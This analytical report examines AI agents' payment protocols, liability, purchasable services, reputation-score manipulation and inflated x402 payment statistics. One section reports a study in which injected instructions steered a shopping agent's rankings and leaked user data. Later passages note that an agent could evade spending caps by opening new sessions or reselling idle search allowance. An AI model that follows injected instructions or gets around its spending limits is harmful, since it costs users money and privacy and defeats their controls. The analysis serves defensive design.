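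AP2 lets a person approve limits and then leave, but current consumer products rarely work this way. ChatGPT Wallet and Link require approval for each purchase, and Meta's Muse agent has a similar check, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). An agent in these products can propose purchases but has almost no discretion over the money. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so merchants may have to support several for some time.

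### Malicious instructions

Tight limits are partly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks. They treat every language model in the system as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to check the mandates. If an attacker misleads the agent, the mandate still limits the loss.

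*Whispers of Wealth*, a study from early 2026, tested a working shopping agent that used AP2. Simple malicious instructions could change which product the agent ranked first and make it reveal private user data. The study predates version 0.2, but signed limits would solve only part of the problem. An attacker could do little with the sneaker mandate, which names one shoe at one shop. If the mandate allowed any of twenty products, the attacker could steer the agent to the worst one at the highest permitted price. Spending limits also don't protect private information the agent already has.

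### Who answers for a wrong purchase?

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card can reverse it in a chargeback. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence, and the card network's rules determine who bears the loss. ACP does not change this process. OpenAI's specification leaves refunds and chargebacks to the shop and its processor, and OpenAI is not the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods.

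AP2 provides evidence for disputes but does not decide them. If the shop sends the wrong size of sneaker, its signed cart shows what it promised, and the shop should lose the dispute as it would against a human buyer. If the user approved a list of shoes and the agent chose a bad one, the same documents help the shop. The user can return the shoes or complain to the company that provides the agent, whose terms of service may well matter more than AP2. Who should pay is less clear when a purchase exceeds the user's limits but goes through anyway. The shop, the credential provider and the processor each had something to check, and AP2's specification does not say how to divide the loss among them.

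Payment law leaves much of this unsettled because legislators wrote it for human buyers. US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who gives an agent a card and asks it to shop has given it at least some authority. It is unclear whether that authority covers a purchase the agent made because it misread an instruction.

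US debit card rules could be even less favourable to the user. If a consumer gives a card to another person, and that person spends more than they agreed, the bank can generally treat the payments as authorised until the consumer tells it to stop. If a court treated an agent like that other person, the user would bear the cost of its mistakes. The same would be true if the court treated the agent as the user's tool, because the payments would then be the user's own. The user has a better case when an attacker has taken control of the agent, since that looks more like ordinary fraud.

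The user probably can't get out of the sale by arguing that no person agreed to it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviews its terms. A credit card holder can still dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

In the European Union, it is less clear whether an agent can pay by card while its user is away. Banks there must authenticate the payer for most online payments, and the authentication must cover a specific amount and payee. A user's approval of a finished cart can meet this requirement. An approval of "up to $200" doesn't specify the amount, so the payment might have to qualify for an exception, such as the one for payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement.

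How an agent pays also affects what a user can recover. If an agent pays through x402 under AP2, the mandates show what the user authorised just as clearly as in a card purchase, but the stablecoin transfer still cannot be reversed.

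## What can an agent buy, and what is not for sale to it?

Small digital purchases are the easiest for an agent to make by itself, because most consumer card products still require a person to approve each order. Sellers that use x402 or MPP offer searches, data, remote browsers and AI models for a fraction of a cent to a few dollars. Computing power costs more and usually requires an account, and some things an agent may need have no price.

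### Data and software tools

Several companies sell web search to any agent with a funded wallet. You.com charges $0.005 per search and, according to its *x402* guide, another $0.001 for the full text of each result. Exa charges $0.007 for an ordinary search and $0.012 for a deep one. Mercator, a marketplace from Tempo, sells many tools through one address, including company data at $0.06, the text of a web page at $0.002 and running a short program at $0.006. Buying through Mercator can cost more, as it lists an Exa search at $0.015, about twice Exa's own price for an ordinary one.

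An agent can find sellers by searching a directory. Tempo's *Discover MPP services* describes one that lets software compare offers, although only the price in the seller's own 402 reply is binding. MPP's maintainers review each entry and may reject a service that duplicates an existing one. The review keeps out some junk, but an agent that relies on the directory may never see a cheaper competitor. A separate listing, MPPScan, accepts sellers without that review.

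Some websites have no interface for software, so an agent has to use them through a browser. Browserbase rents remote browsers for $0.01 per five minutes, or $0.12 an hour, and Steel charges $0.10 an hour. Both accept USDC without requiring an account.

Browser Use also works without an account, but it sells prepaid credit tied to the agent's wallet. Every new session requires another payment, $1 by default, even if credit remains. The latest version of the service doesn't accept wallet payments and requires an ordinary API key.

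Even when an agent doesn't need an account, a person usually has to set up the wallet. Browser Use instructs users to install a wallet, buy USDC and copy out the private key. Exa's *What is MPP?* suggests a Tempo wallet, which the user authorises by opening a link. The agent can then sometimes buy an account. Mobula, a seller of blockchain data, lets agents pay to subscribe to a plan, add credit and create their own API keys.

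### Inference

An agent that runs on a cheap model may need help from a better one. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Small models cost far less. *Model pricing*, an October 2026 price list from the reseller PayPerQ, includes Claude Haiku 5.5 at about $0.11 for input and $0.53 for output.

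Model makers generally sell through accounts, but Tempo's *Pay for AI models per request* describes a way to buy without an account with the maker. An agent can send a request for an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model to an address that Tempo runs and pay in stablecoins, so it buys from an intermediary rather than from the maker. BlockRun sells inference in a similar way through x402, and also offers agents several weaker models for free.

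Resale can add little to the price. PayPerQ charges $10.55 and $52.75 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, 5.5% more than the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). The larger risk is that the agent depends on the reseller's access to models. If a model's maker cuts off the reseller or withholds a new model from it, the reseller's customers can't get access by paying more.

### Servers and AI chips

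Companies publish prices for renting AI chips, but an agent cannot always buy at those prices. *AI inference*, an index of sellers from the payment vendor xpay, lists Replicate's rate for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as $0.001097 per second, or $3.95 an hour. RunPod and Modal also publish their rates, but all three companies normally bill an account that a person has opened.

Agents without such an account have fewer choices. They can pay per run for short programs on services such as Mercator, or buy servers with stablecoins from Conway, a marketplace built for agents. Anthropic rents out a place for agents to run at $0.08 per hour plus the cost of tokens, but only to its account holders.

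### A shopping list for a research task

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the environmental claims of ten battery makers. The agent runs fifty searches and opens each company's website in a remote browser for five minutes. It rents an H100 for an hour to sort several thousand documents with an open model. Finally, it sends 20,000 tokens of notes to Claude Fable 5.2 and gets back a 4,000-token critique.

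| Item | Seller and price | Cost | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 searches | You.com, $0.005 each | $0.25 | Fund a wallet once |
| 10 browser sessions | Browserbase, $0.01 each | $0.10 | Nothing more, if the wallet is on Base |
| 1 call to a stronger model | Anthropic, $8 and $40 per million tokens | $0.32 | Open an account and create a key, or let the agent use a reseller |
| 1 hour on an H100 | Replicate, $0.001097 per second | $3.95 | Open an account and add a payment method |
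| **Total** | | **$4.62** | |

The searches and browser sessions make up 60 of the 62 purchases but only 8% of the cost. The chip makes up 85%, and it is the item the agent is most likely to need a person's help to get. If somebody opened the accounts in advance, the agent could buy everything on the list by itself. Otherwise, it could still search and browse, but it would have to read the documents with whatever model it already runs on.

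Paying per request can also be slower than using an account. You.com gives each buyer at most ten price quotes a minute, so an agent that asked for a new quote before each of its fifty searches would need at least four minutes. Higher limits require a contract with You.com's sales team.

### How one agent hires another

Suppose the same agent wants to pay a specialist subagent $5 to check 200 citations. It has to find one, agree on a price, make sure it gets the work it pays for, and decide whether a subagent it hasn't used before is reliable.

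Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, standardises how agents communicate with each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, web address and skills. The client agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result. Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*, pointed out that A2A gave agents no general way to find the cards of agents they didn't already know, and no way to pay. They proposed publishing the cards on a blockchain, where any agent could look them up, and adding x402 so that the client would pay before the hired agent did the work.

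Paying in advance is reasonable for a half-cent search. With a $5 job, the client could lose its money to a subagent that does nothing, whereas paying afterwards would put the subagent at risk. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from early 2026, deals with this by escrow:

1. The client creates a job that names the subagent, a deadline and an evaluator, which decides whether the work is acceptable.
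2. The client locks the $5 in a program on the blockchain.
3. The subagent does the work and submits it, or a hash of it.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which releases the $5 to the subagent, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client can get its money back.

The arrangement depends on the evaluator. A simple program could check that each quotation appears in the cited document, but not whether the document supports the argument. Another AI model could judge that, for a fee and with some errors. The client may also act as evaluator, but it could then reject good work, read it anyway and keep the $5.

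### Reputation under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that went live in January 2026, is meant to help an agent judge strangers. It defines three public registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing its services. Clients leave scores in the Reputation Registry. Independent checkers can record verdicts on an agent's work in the Validation Registry, for example after rerunning a computation. Because owners can transfer identity tokens, a buyer could acquire an agent's good record along with its identity.

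In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and score on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. Nobody had yet deployed the Validation Registry on these blockchains.

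The number of registrations has grown since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains in August. About 5% of them offered a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to software tools.

The scores are easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number as a score and its built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has n scores with an average of m, one more score of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to any target τ. For example, if nine clients have given an agent an average of 70, one score of 270 raises its average to 90. A large negative score can ruin a competitor's average in the same way.

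Capping scores at 100 would help only a little. In this example, an attacker would need 18 perfect scores instead of one score of 270. Leaving a score on Base typically costs $0.0027 in network fees, so all 18 would cost about five cents and might win a $5 job. For the median agent in the study, one perfect score was enough to reach 90 even with a cap.

Most reviewers don't show that they were ever customers. At least 98.7% of the scores on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no USDC transfers of the kind that x402 uses.

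Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' wallets got their first funds. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable members of coordinated groups. Without those reviewers' scores, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no scores left. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls a group of wallets, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents.

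The plain average in ERC-8004 is not meant to be a finished measure of trust. The standard instructs clients to choose whose scores to count, and its registry is meant as a base on which other companies will build better rating systems. But an agent that meets a stranger has no obvious way to know which reviewers are honest.

Xiong and colleagues recommend, among other changes, that each score refer to a real payment or task. An owner could still hire their own agent from a second wallet, get the payment back, and post a fake review for only the network fee. They therefore also recommend limiting the influence of wallets with a common source of funds. Until something like this exists, an agent can sensibly hire strangers only for work it can check easily or for sums it can afford to lose.

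### Human work

Agents can already buy some human work as finished services. When MPP launched in March 2026, an agent could pay PostalForm to print and mail a letter, or order a sandwich in New York City for a person to collect. Travala, a travel company, lets people use an agent such as Claude to book hotels from a choice of 2.2 million properties. These purchases are simple because the seller has set the price and organised the workers.

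Hiring a person directly is harder. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents book people for errands at rates the workers set themselves. Unlike an hour on an H100, an hour of human help has no standard price. The agent also has to judge work it can't see, perhaps from a photograph, and the worker has to trust that anonymous software will pay. For skilled or regulated work, such as a legal opinion or a building inspection, the professional will usually want to know which person or company the client is. A wallet alone doesn't identify the client, so a person or company has to take responsibility for the agent.

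### Amazon's spending limits

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells developers a payment service that limits how much their agents can spend. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, published in August 2026, the service works with both x402 and MPP. The user puts money in a Coinbase or Stripe wallet and gives the agent permission to spend it. The agent never receives the developer's wallet credentials.

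The developer then opens a "payment session" with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* lets the agent spend up to $100 within 60 minutes. If the agent has already spent $97, AWS will sign a $3 payment but refuse one for $5. After the hour, AWS refuses all payments, and unspent money stays in the user's wallet.

As with AP2's mandates, ordinary code enforces these limits. A session limits how much the agent can spend and for how long, but it doesn't ensure that the purchases are useful, so an agent could spend the whole $100 on worthless data.

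AWS enforces the limits, but the developer chooses them and may leave out the spending cap. AWS also provides a tool that lets a coding agent create payment sessions. If an agent that spends money could also create sessions, it could open a new one each time it reached the cap. The cap therefore depends on the developer restricting who can create sessions.

The cloud provider also influences what the agent can find. During the trial period, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* advertised a Coinbase directory of more than 10,000 paid services. AWS has since replaced it with a selection based on factors such as availability and description quality. An agent that finds sellers only through this selection can't buy anything outside it, whatever its balance.

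### What money alone does not buy

Some of the strongest AI models have a price but are not open to every buyer. Anthropic's price list of August 31, 2026 marks Claude Mythos 5.1 as having "limited availability". It costs the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which has no such mark, so the barrier for most buyers is Anthropic's permission, not the price. A reseller could pass on its access only if Anthropic allowed it.

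Other sellers check who the customer is. In 2025, OpenAI began asking developers to verify their organisation with a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models. The law requires banks and other regulated financial companies to identify their customers. An agent can pay such a company's fees but has no passport, so a person or a registered business has to pass the check.

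An agent also needs more than money to rent large amounts of computing power. At Replicate's hourly rate, a thousand H100s for 30 days would cost about $2.8 million. Cloud providers commonly limit how many high-end chips a new account may rent, and a customer who wants thousands usually negotiates a contract months ahead. The provider will want to know what the chips are for and whether the customer can keep paying. Per-request payment protocols don't speed up that negotiation.

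Confidentiality can depend on having an account too. You.com offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store their queries. It can't offer this to an agent that pays by x402, because the promise is part of a contract with a particular customer. The agent gets the same search results, but a law firm whose agent searches for a client's name might not be able to pay for searches this way.

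Finally, many tasks depend on data and systems whose owners may grant access but don't sell it. To find out why a company's sales fell, an agent may need the company's internal database. The company can give the agent a login for free, but a stranger's agent couldn't legitimately buy one for $1,000. The same is true of access to a patient's medical records or permission to change a company's website code.

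## How much are agents actually buying?

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, estimates that AI agents paid between $154,000 and $1.9 million through x402 in the protocol's first sixteen months. Other published totals range from a few million dollars to $2.6 billion in a single month. Much of the disagreement is about which payments to count, because a blockchain records payments but not whether an agent made them.

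### What a blockchain records

The record of an x402 payment contains the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, the time and the address that submitted the transfer. An agent that decides it needs a weather forecast and buys one for a cent leaves the same kind of record as a ten-line script that buys the forecast every hour with no AI model involved, or a seller that sends a cent from one of its own wallets to another.

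x402 sellers have a motive for wash trading, which means trading with yourself to make a market look busier. Public rankings list services by number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens point to x402's growth. Wash trading also costs very little, since the money comes back and the facilitator normally pays the network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base and estimated that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $355,583 in network fees.

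Ling and colleagues traced one group of 337 wallets that sent 31.6 million payments to a single address. The payments totaled $415,765, of which 98% went back to the wallet that had funded the group. The net cost was $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operator's intent, because a platform moving money between its own wallets for bookkeeping could produce the same pattern. Either way, these were not 31.6 million purchases by independent customers. Three other wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

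Speculation also added to the count. PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could create only by paying through x402, launched in October 2025, and daily payments on Base jumped by about 1.5 million. The number of wallets making a payment fell from 175,234 that month to 14,581 in January.

Coinbase's facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, and the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. Some of the busiest groups of wallets also shut down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. According to BeInCrypto, the data company Artemis recorded a drop from 731,000 payments a day in December to 57,000 in February.

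### How much goes to independent sellers?

Many of the usual signs of fake trading don't work for agents, because a real agent may also pay around the clock, repeat the same tiny price and get its money from a company that funds thousands of other wallets. So Ling and colleagues checked whether the money ever left the group of wallets it came from. Their data cover $44.1 million on Base from September 17, 2025, to June 23, 2026.

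About 21% of the payments, with 54% of the value, were certainly fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or all the money stayed in a closed loop. Another 64% of payments, with 17% of the value, went between wallets in the same linked group. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify. Excluding only the certain fakes leaves at most $20.3 million of independent activity. The lower figure, $187,861, is the value of the payments in that remaining 15% that went to services in Coinbase's public catalogue.

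The upper figure is more than a hundred times the lower one, and blockchain data can't narrow the range. The lower figure leaves out every seller that isn't in the catalogue. The upper figure includes $7.4 million that moved within linked groups, and some of that money may have paid for real sales. For example, if a company gives wallets to its customers' agents and also sells those agents data, their purchases would look like transfers within a linked group.

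An independent buyer may also be a programmer's script rather than an agent. If a script buys price data from a catalogued seller, that purchase counts toward the $187,861 too. But the buyers of catalogued services seem to be working for real people, because their payments rose and fell strongly over the day, while fictitious payments continued at nearly the same rate day and night. People may be giving their agents tasks, or running their scripts, during working hours.

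### Which payers look like agents?

TRM Labs looked for agents more directly. It started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, that known facilitators had handled on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and September 2026. Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

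A permissive test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. Payers that met it accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.92 million. A strict test also required that the payer kept paying for months and had either registered as an agent under ERC-8004 or paid more than one seller. That reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $154,000. Over sixteen months, this averages about $9,600 a month, which is within Hodge's estimate of $5,000 to $11,000 for agents' monthly spending.

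Both tests would miss some real agents. The agent that researched battery makers in the previous section paid different small prices for searches and browser sessions, so it would pass the permissive test. It would have failed if it had bought only the searches, all at one price. Hodge acknowledges that the method may classify such single-purpose agents as scripts. An agent that only rents servers for several dollars each would also fail, so the tests are worst at detecting the purchases that add most to an agent's capacity. If an operator opens a new wallet for every task, no wallet lasts long enough to pass the strict test.

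Ordinary software can also pass these tests. A script that uses a metered AI service passes the permissive test because it pays a different amount each time. If it runs for months and also pays a second seller, it passes the strict test. Registration under ERC-8004 adds little certainty because many registered agents are placeholders.

### Why the totals differ

The largest total comes from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), which covers August 2026. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every USDC transfer made on five blockchains with the kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses, and found 18.3 million, worth $2.59 billion. But other software uses the same authorisations for purposes unrelated to agents. One contract on Arbitrum, which moves USDC from one blockchain to another, received 88% of the money, with a median payment of $749. Without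 it the total is $317 million, and that still includes deposits at a trading venue and ordinary shop checkouts.

TRM avoids most of this by counting only transfers that known facilitators submitted. Ling and colleagues applied a similar rule on Base. All transfers of this type came to $772 million, while those submitted by 30 known facilitators came to $44.1 million. The rule removed 94% of the value but less than 3% of the payments, because the excluded transfers were much larger. It also misses transfers submitted by any facilitator not yet on the list.

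Estimates for the same month can also differ. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article by Levine from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, compares three figures for one 30-day period. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. Blockchain data from the analytics company Allium showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an Artemis analyst filtered out wash trades.

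Others have kept citing the $24 million figure. On July 8, the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cited $24 million and 75 million payments for a recent 30-day period. In October, iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gave the same two numbers for July. If these numbers were right, one month would account for nearly half the money that TRM found in sixteen months.

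A report that Visa commissioned also used data from Artemis. It counted 109.6 million x402 payments, totaling $15.0 million, by April 21, 2026, after removing wash trades and tests. That is more than five times the number of payments that Ling and colleagues found outside linked groups on Base by June. Artemis covers other blockchains too, but its filter probably also keeps many payments between related wallets.

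| Source | Period | Payments counted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402, without identified wash trades and tests | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Known facilitators on Base | $44.1 million in all, of which $187,861 to $20.3 million is independent |
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | May 2025 to September 2026 | Known facilitators on three blockchains | $52.7 million in all, of which $154,000 to $1.9 million looks agentic |
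| Bitquery | August 2026 | Every USDC transfer of x402's type on five blockchains | $2.59 billion in all, or $317 million without one bridge |

### Two loops and many idle sellers

Bitquery separates agents from other payers mainly by price, assuming that agents pay fractions of a cent where people pay dollars. By this test, 71% of August's payments came from agents. The test doesn't distinguish agents from scripts, and it may miss an agent that buys $0.50 research reports.

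Two repeating patterns made up 83% of these supposed agent payments. On Base, one wallet paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second, at roughly 0.7 cents each. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen recipients. Thousands of buyers and sellers made up the rest, with about 2.2 million payments a month. If those averaged one cent, they would be worth $22,000 a month, which is not far above TRM's estimate of what agents spend.

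Because so few participants account for so much of the traffic, growth in the number of payments is weak evidence of growing demand. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) reports a weekly high for the year of 8.7 million payments in mid-August, up from under a million in March. The Base wallet had started buying only a month before that high. Although the number of payments recovered in the spring, their value did not. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the filtered value had fallen 77% from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million.

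Solana may have a more varied market. Bitquery counted more than 800,000 payments of a cent or less there on one day in August, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them. But Ling and colleagues found that one address received 65% of Solana's x402 payments up to June. Bitquery's sample includes any tiny transfer whose network fee someone else paid, so some of the variety could be spam.

Most sellers earn very little. Of the 54,383 addresses that took a payment on Base in August, the median received $2.50 for the month. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers took any payment in August. But about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still selling a month later. Jin and colleagues separately counted 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers on Base.

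The number of services on offer is also a poor guide to what agents can buy. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 recipients. Two sellers had posted 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. Only 249 recipients had ever earned $10 or more. The researchers sent unpaid requests to the 910 websites behind the listings, and just over half replied with a price.

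Purchases are cheap partly because facilitators cover the network fee. The median payment on Base in August was 0.6 cents, and a typical purchase would cost an agent about 20% more if the largest facilitator there passed the fee on to buyers. Batch settlement could reduce the fee, but that facilitator still submitted each payment separately.

### What wallets do with their money

Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, studied how people fund x402 wallets and how quickly those funds are spent. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the company's October report, in which Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents.

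The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About two thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour. Around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. According to BTC-ECHO, Chainalysis takes this as a sign that people set up wallets for particular jobs and then keep using them.

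That is plausible, but the change in speed may have other causes. Many of the people who bought PING in late 2025 probably used crypto wallets they had owned for months, which would account for much of the 73 days. Wallets used for wash trading also spend quickly and receive regular deposits. Ling and colleagues found one operator that got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer. The figures would be better evidence of demand if they covered only wallets that pay independent sellers.

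Most payments are small, but they account for little of the value. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports from the same Chainalysis study that payments above $1 rose from 49% of the value to 95% by early 2026, and suggests that agents had started to buy bigger things, such as hours on AI chips. However, TRM found that most of the x402 commerce it could identify on Base in the first half of 2026 went through a single payment contract, not to a broad set of merchants.

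Visa's article describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents for x402. The same imbalance explains this discrepancy, because a few large payments raise the average while a typical payment may well be under a cent.

### What the money buys

Inference is the largest category of purchase in the Chainalysis data, followed by data and search. Agents, or at least the software behind these wallets, therefore pay for inference as well as information. FintecDaily gives typical prices of two cents for a model's answer and eight cents for generated code.

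US wallets made 88.1% of the inference payments that Chainalysis could locate, and Chinese wallets made 0.1%. According to iProUP, Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, suggests that Chinese developers run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own servers. If so, Chinese agents may use a lot of inference without paying for it through x402. However, Chinese wallets made about 90% of the payments for code audits, mainly to AgentLISA, which checks blockchain programs for flaws.

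The mix of purchases has changed a lot over time. Hodge found that much of the money in late 2025 went to speculation, including joke tokens, and to one AI analysis service that received a burst of payments. AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026, when an intermediary that routes agents' payments began to handle purchases of these services.

In Levine's more everyday examples, developers' agents buy web scraping from Firecrawl at a cent a query, browser sessions from Browserbase and images from Freepik. Sales teams' agents buy contact details through StableEnrich, which combines several data providers behind one x402 address. Levine bought the data for the article the same way, for $0.47 in total.

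Buyers have shown little interest in paying variable prices. The 11 addresses on Base that advertised x402's variable-price "upto" scheme had earned at most $1,041 in total by June, even counting their fixed-price sales.

### Purchases that never reach a blockchain

These totals exclude what agents buy through accounts with sellers. If a company's agents use $10,000 of inference a month through an API key, the purchase appears in the model maker's billing records but not in the x402 data. Since model makers generally sell through accounts, agents' total spending on inference is probably far higher than the x402 figures.

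The x402 data also leaves out card purchases. According to BTC-ECHO, Circle expects agents that shop for consumers to pay by card, and software that buys from other software to pay in stablecoins. Consumer orders are usually larger, so a modest number of them could be worth more than all the x402 payments that look agentic. But card transactions aren't public, and Visa's article gives no total for those that agents start.

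MPP falls between the two. Artemis counted about 115,000 payments worth $25,000 in the few weeks after MPP launched in March 2026, an average of 22 cents. Dune's *agentic payments*, the guide to a public dataset, explains that the dataset covers only MPP payments on the Tempo blockchain, which leaves out card payments. A thousand purchases in one MPP session or x402 batch may also appear as a single payment. Payment counts can therefore be too low in some places, even though wash trading inflates them in others.

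The x402 figures show that few buyers have so far wanted to pay strangers per request, and that those who do mostly spend pennies. The figures are poor evidence of what agents can do. An agent with $100 in its wallet can buy the same searches whether or not anyone else does, and its developer may simply have found an API key more convenient. A tenfold rise in payments also wouldn't show that agents had become better at spending. The wallet on Base that pays three times a second may not need an AI model, and the blockchain doesn't record who chose the seller or whether a purchase helped with a task.

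## Is a restricted budget as good as money?

Many of the credentials that people give to agents can be used to pay only one seller, or to buy only certain goods. Economists have studied similar restrictions for decades, because governments often give poor households food or housing, or vouchers for them, instead of cash. Economists call this payment in kind. These vouchers are unrelated to the signed vouchers in x402 and MPP.

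The economist Herman Southworth worked out in 1945 when a voucher differs from cash. In *SNAP and Food Consumption*, Hoynes, McGranahan and Schanzenbach (2015) apply his model to SNAP, the US programme formerly known as food stamps, which pays only for groceries. Suppose a household receives $200 a month in benefits. If it would spend $300 on food anyway, it pays for the first $200 with benefits and has $200 of its own money free for other things, so it ends up with the same goods as if it had received cash. If it would rather spend only $150 on food, it can't put the other $50 in benefits towards the rent.

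### A $10 budget with $6 for search

Suppose an agent has $10 for a task, of which $6 can pay only for web searches. If the agent spends *f* dollars on search, it has 4 − max(0, *f* − 6) dollars for everything else. If all $10 were unrestricted, it would have 10 − *f*. The two amounts are equal when *f* is at least 6. When *f* is less than 6, the agent has 6 − *f* dollars left over that it can't spend on anything but search.

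A publisher might ask the agent to confirm that 1,000 references in a textbook exist. At Exa's price of $0.007 per search, searching once for each reference costs $7, and comparing the results with the references costs another $3 in inference. The agent spends its $6 search allowance, adds $1 of its unrestricted money and uses the remaining $3 for inference. It would have bought the same things with $10 in cash.

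The next user wants several thousand documents sorted, which takes two hours on a rented H100 chip and 50 searches. At Replicate's rate, the chip costs $7.90, and the searches cost $0.35. An agent with $10 in cash and access to a Replicate account could finish the job with $1.75 left. With the restricted budget, it has only $4 for the chip, which pays for about an hour, so it sorts half the documents and leaves $5.65 of its search money unused. It could have done the same work with $4.35 in cash.

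The restriction does so much harm here because more searches can't replace an hour on a chip. It does much less when one good can partly replace another. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) gives the example of a person who has $100 and values two goods equally, with a utility of ln *x* + ln *g*. If the government provides $125 worth of *g*, the person consumes 125 of *g* and 100 of *x*. With $125 in cash, they would choose 112.5 of each. The restriction changes what the person consumes but leaves them only slightly worse off, since $123.61 in cash would be as good for them as the $125 in kind. An agent might be in a similar position if it could answer a factual question either by searching more or by consulting a better model.

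Dividing the budget further makes waste more likely. If the $10 consisted of $6 for search, $3 for inference and $1 for remote browsers, it would equal cash only for a task that needed exactly that mix. But a limit on part of a budget can have little effect when the recipient already spends its own money on the same thing. Hoynes and Schanzenbach studied the introduction of food stamps across about 3,000 US counties between 1961 and 1975. Where the programme arrived, households spent less of their own cash on food, even though their total food spending rose. Similarly, if an agent already spends $7 from its own wallet on search, a developer who gives it an extra $6 for search has in effect given it $6 to spend on anything.

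A recipient is never worse off with cash than with a payment in kind of the same value. Currie and Gahvari think governments restrict help mainly because taxpayers care about what the recipients consume. The user of an agent restricts its budget for a different reason, which is to lose less if the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it. User and agent normally both want the task done well, so a limit that makes the result worse also hurts the user. The protection is worth little for a $10 budget but may be worth a great deal for a $10,000 one.

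### Resale and large marketplaces

Southworth's result assumes that the holder can't sell what the voucher buys. Currie and Gahvari point out that a payment in kind becomes practically the same as cash if people can resell it. Medical care and education are hard to resell, so it is easy to enforce a restriction that limits a payment to them.

Search results and model outputs are easier to pass on. The agent that ran out of money for its chip needed another $3.90 for the second hour. It could raise that by using its idle search allowance to run searches for other agents, if they paid at least 69 cents per dollar of searches. Tying the credential to one agent wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be selling the results and not the credential. But sellers' terms often forbid resale, the developer would probably regard it as misuse, and the agent would have to find customers. A developer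 who wants the limit to hold can avoid giving the agent any way to receive payments.

A much simpler way around a limit is to use a seller that offers many goods. If an agent can spend $6 only at Exa, it can buy little besides searches. If it can spend the money only at Mercator, Tempo's marketplace, it can also buy data or run short programs. However, Exa searches cost more through Mercator, where $6 buys 400 of them, compared with 857 from Exa itself.

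Limiting which seller an agent can buy from restricts the agent only as much as that seller's catalogue does. If a marketplace also sold gift cards or credit for other services, the limit would hardly matter. To control what the agent buys, the user has to restrict the items themselves, as AP2's checkout mandates can. Someone who can see the items also has to check them against that restriction.

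### Do people treat money as fungible?

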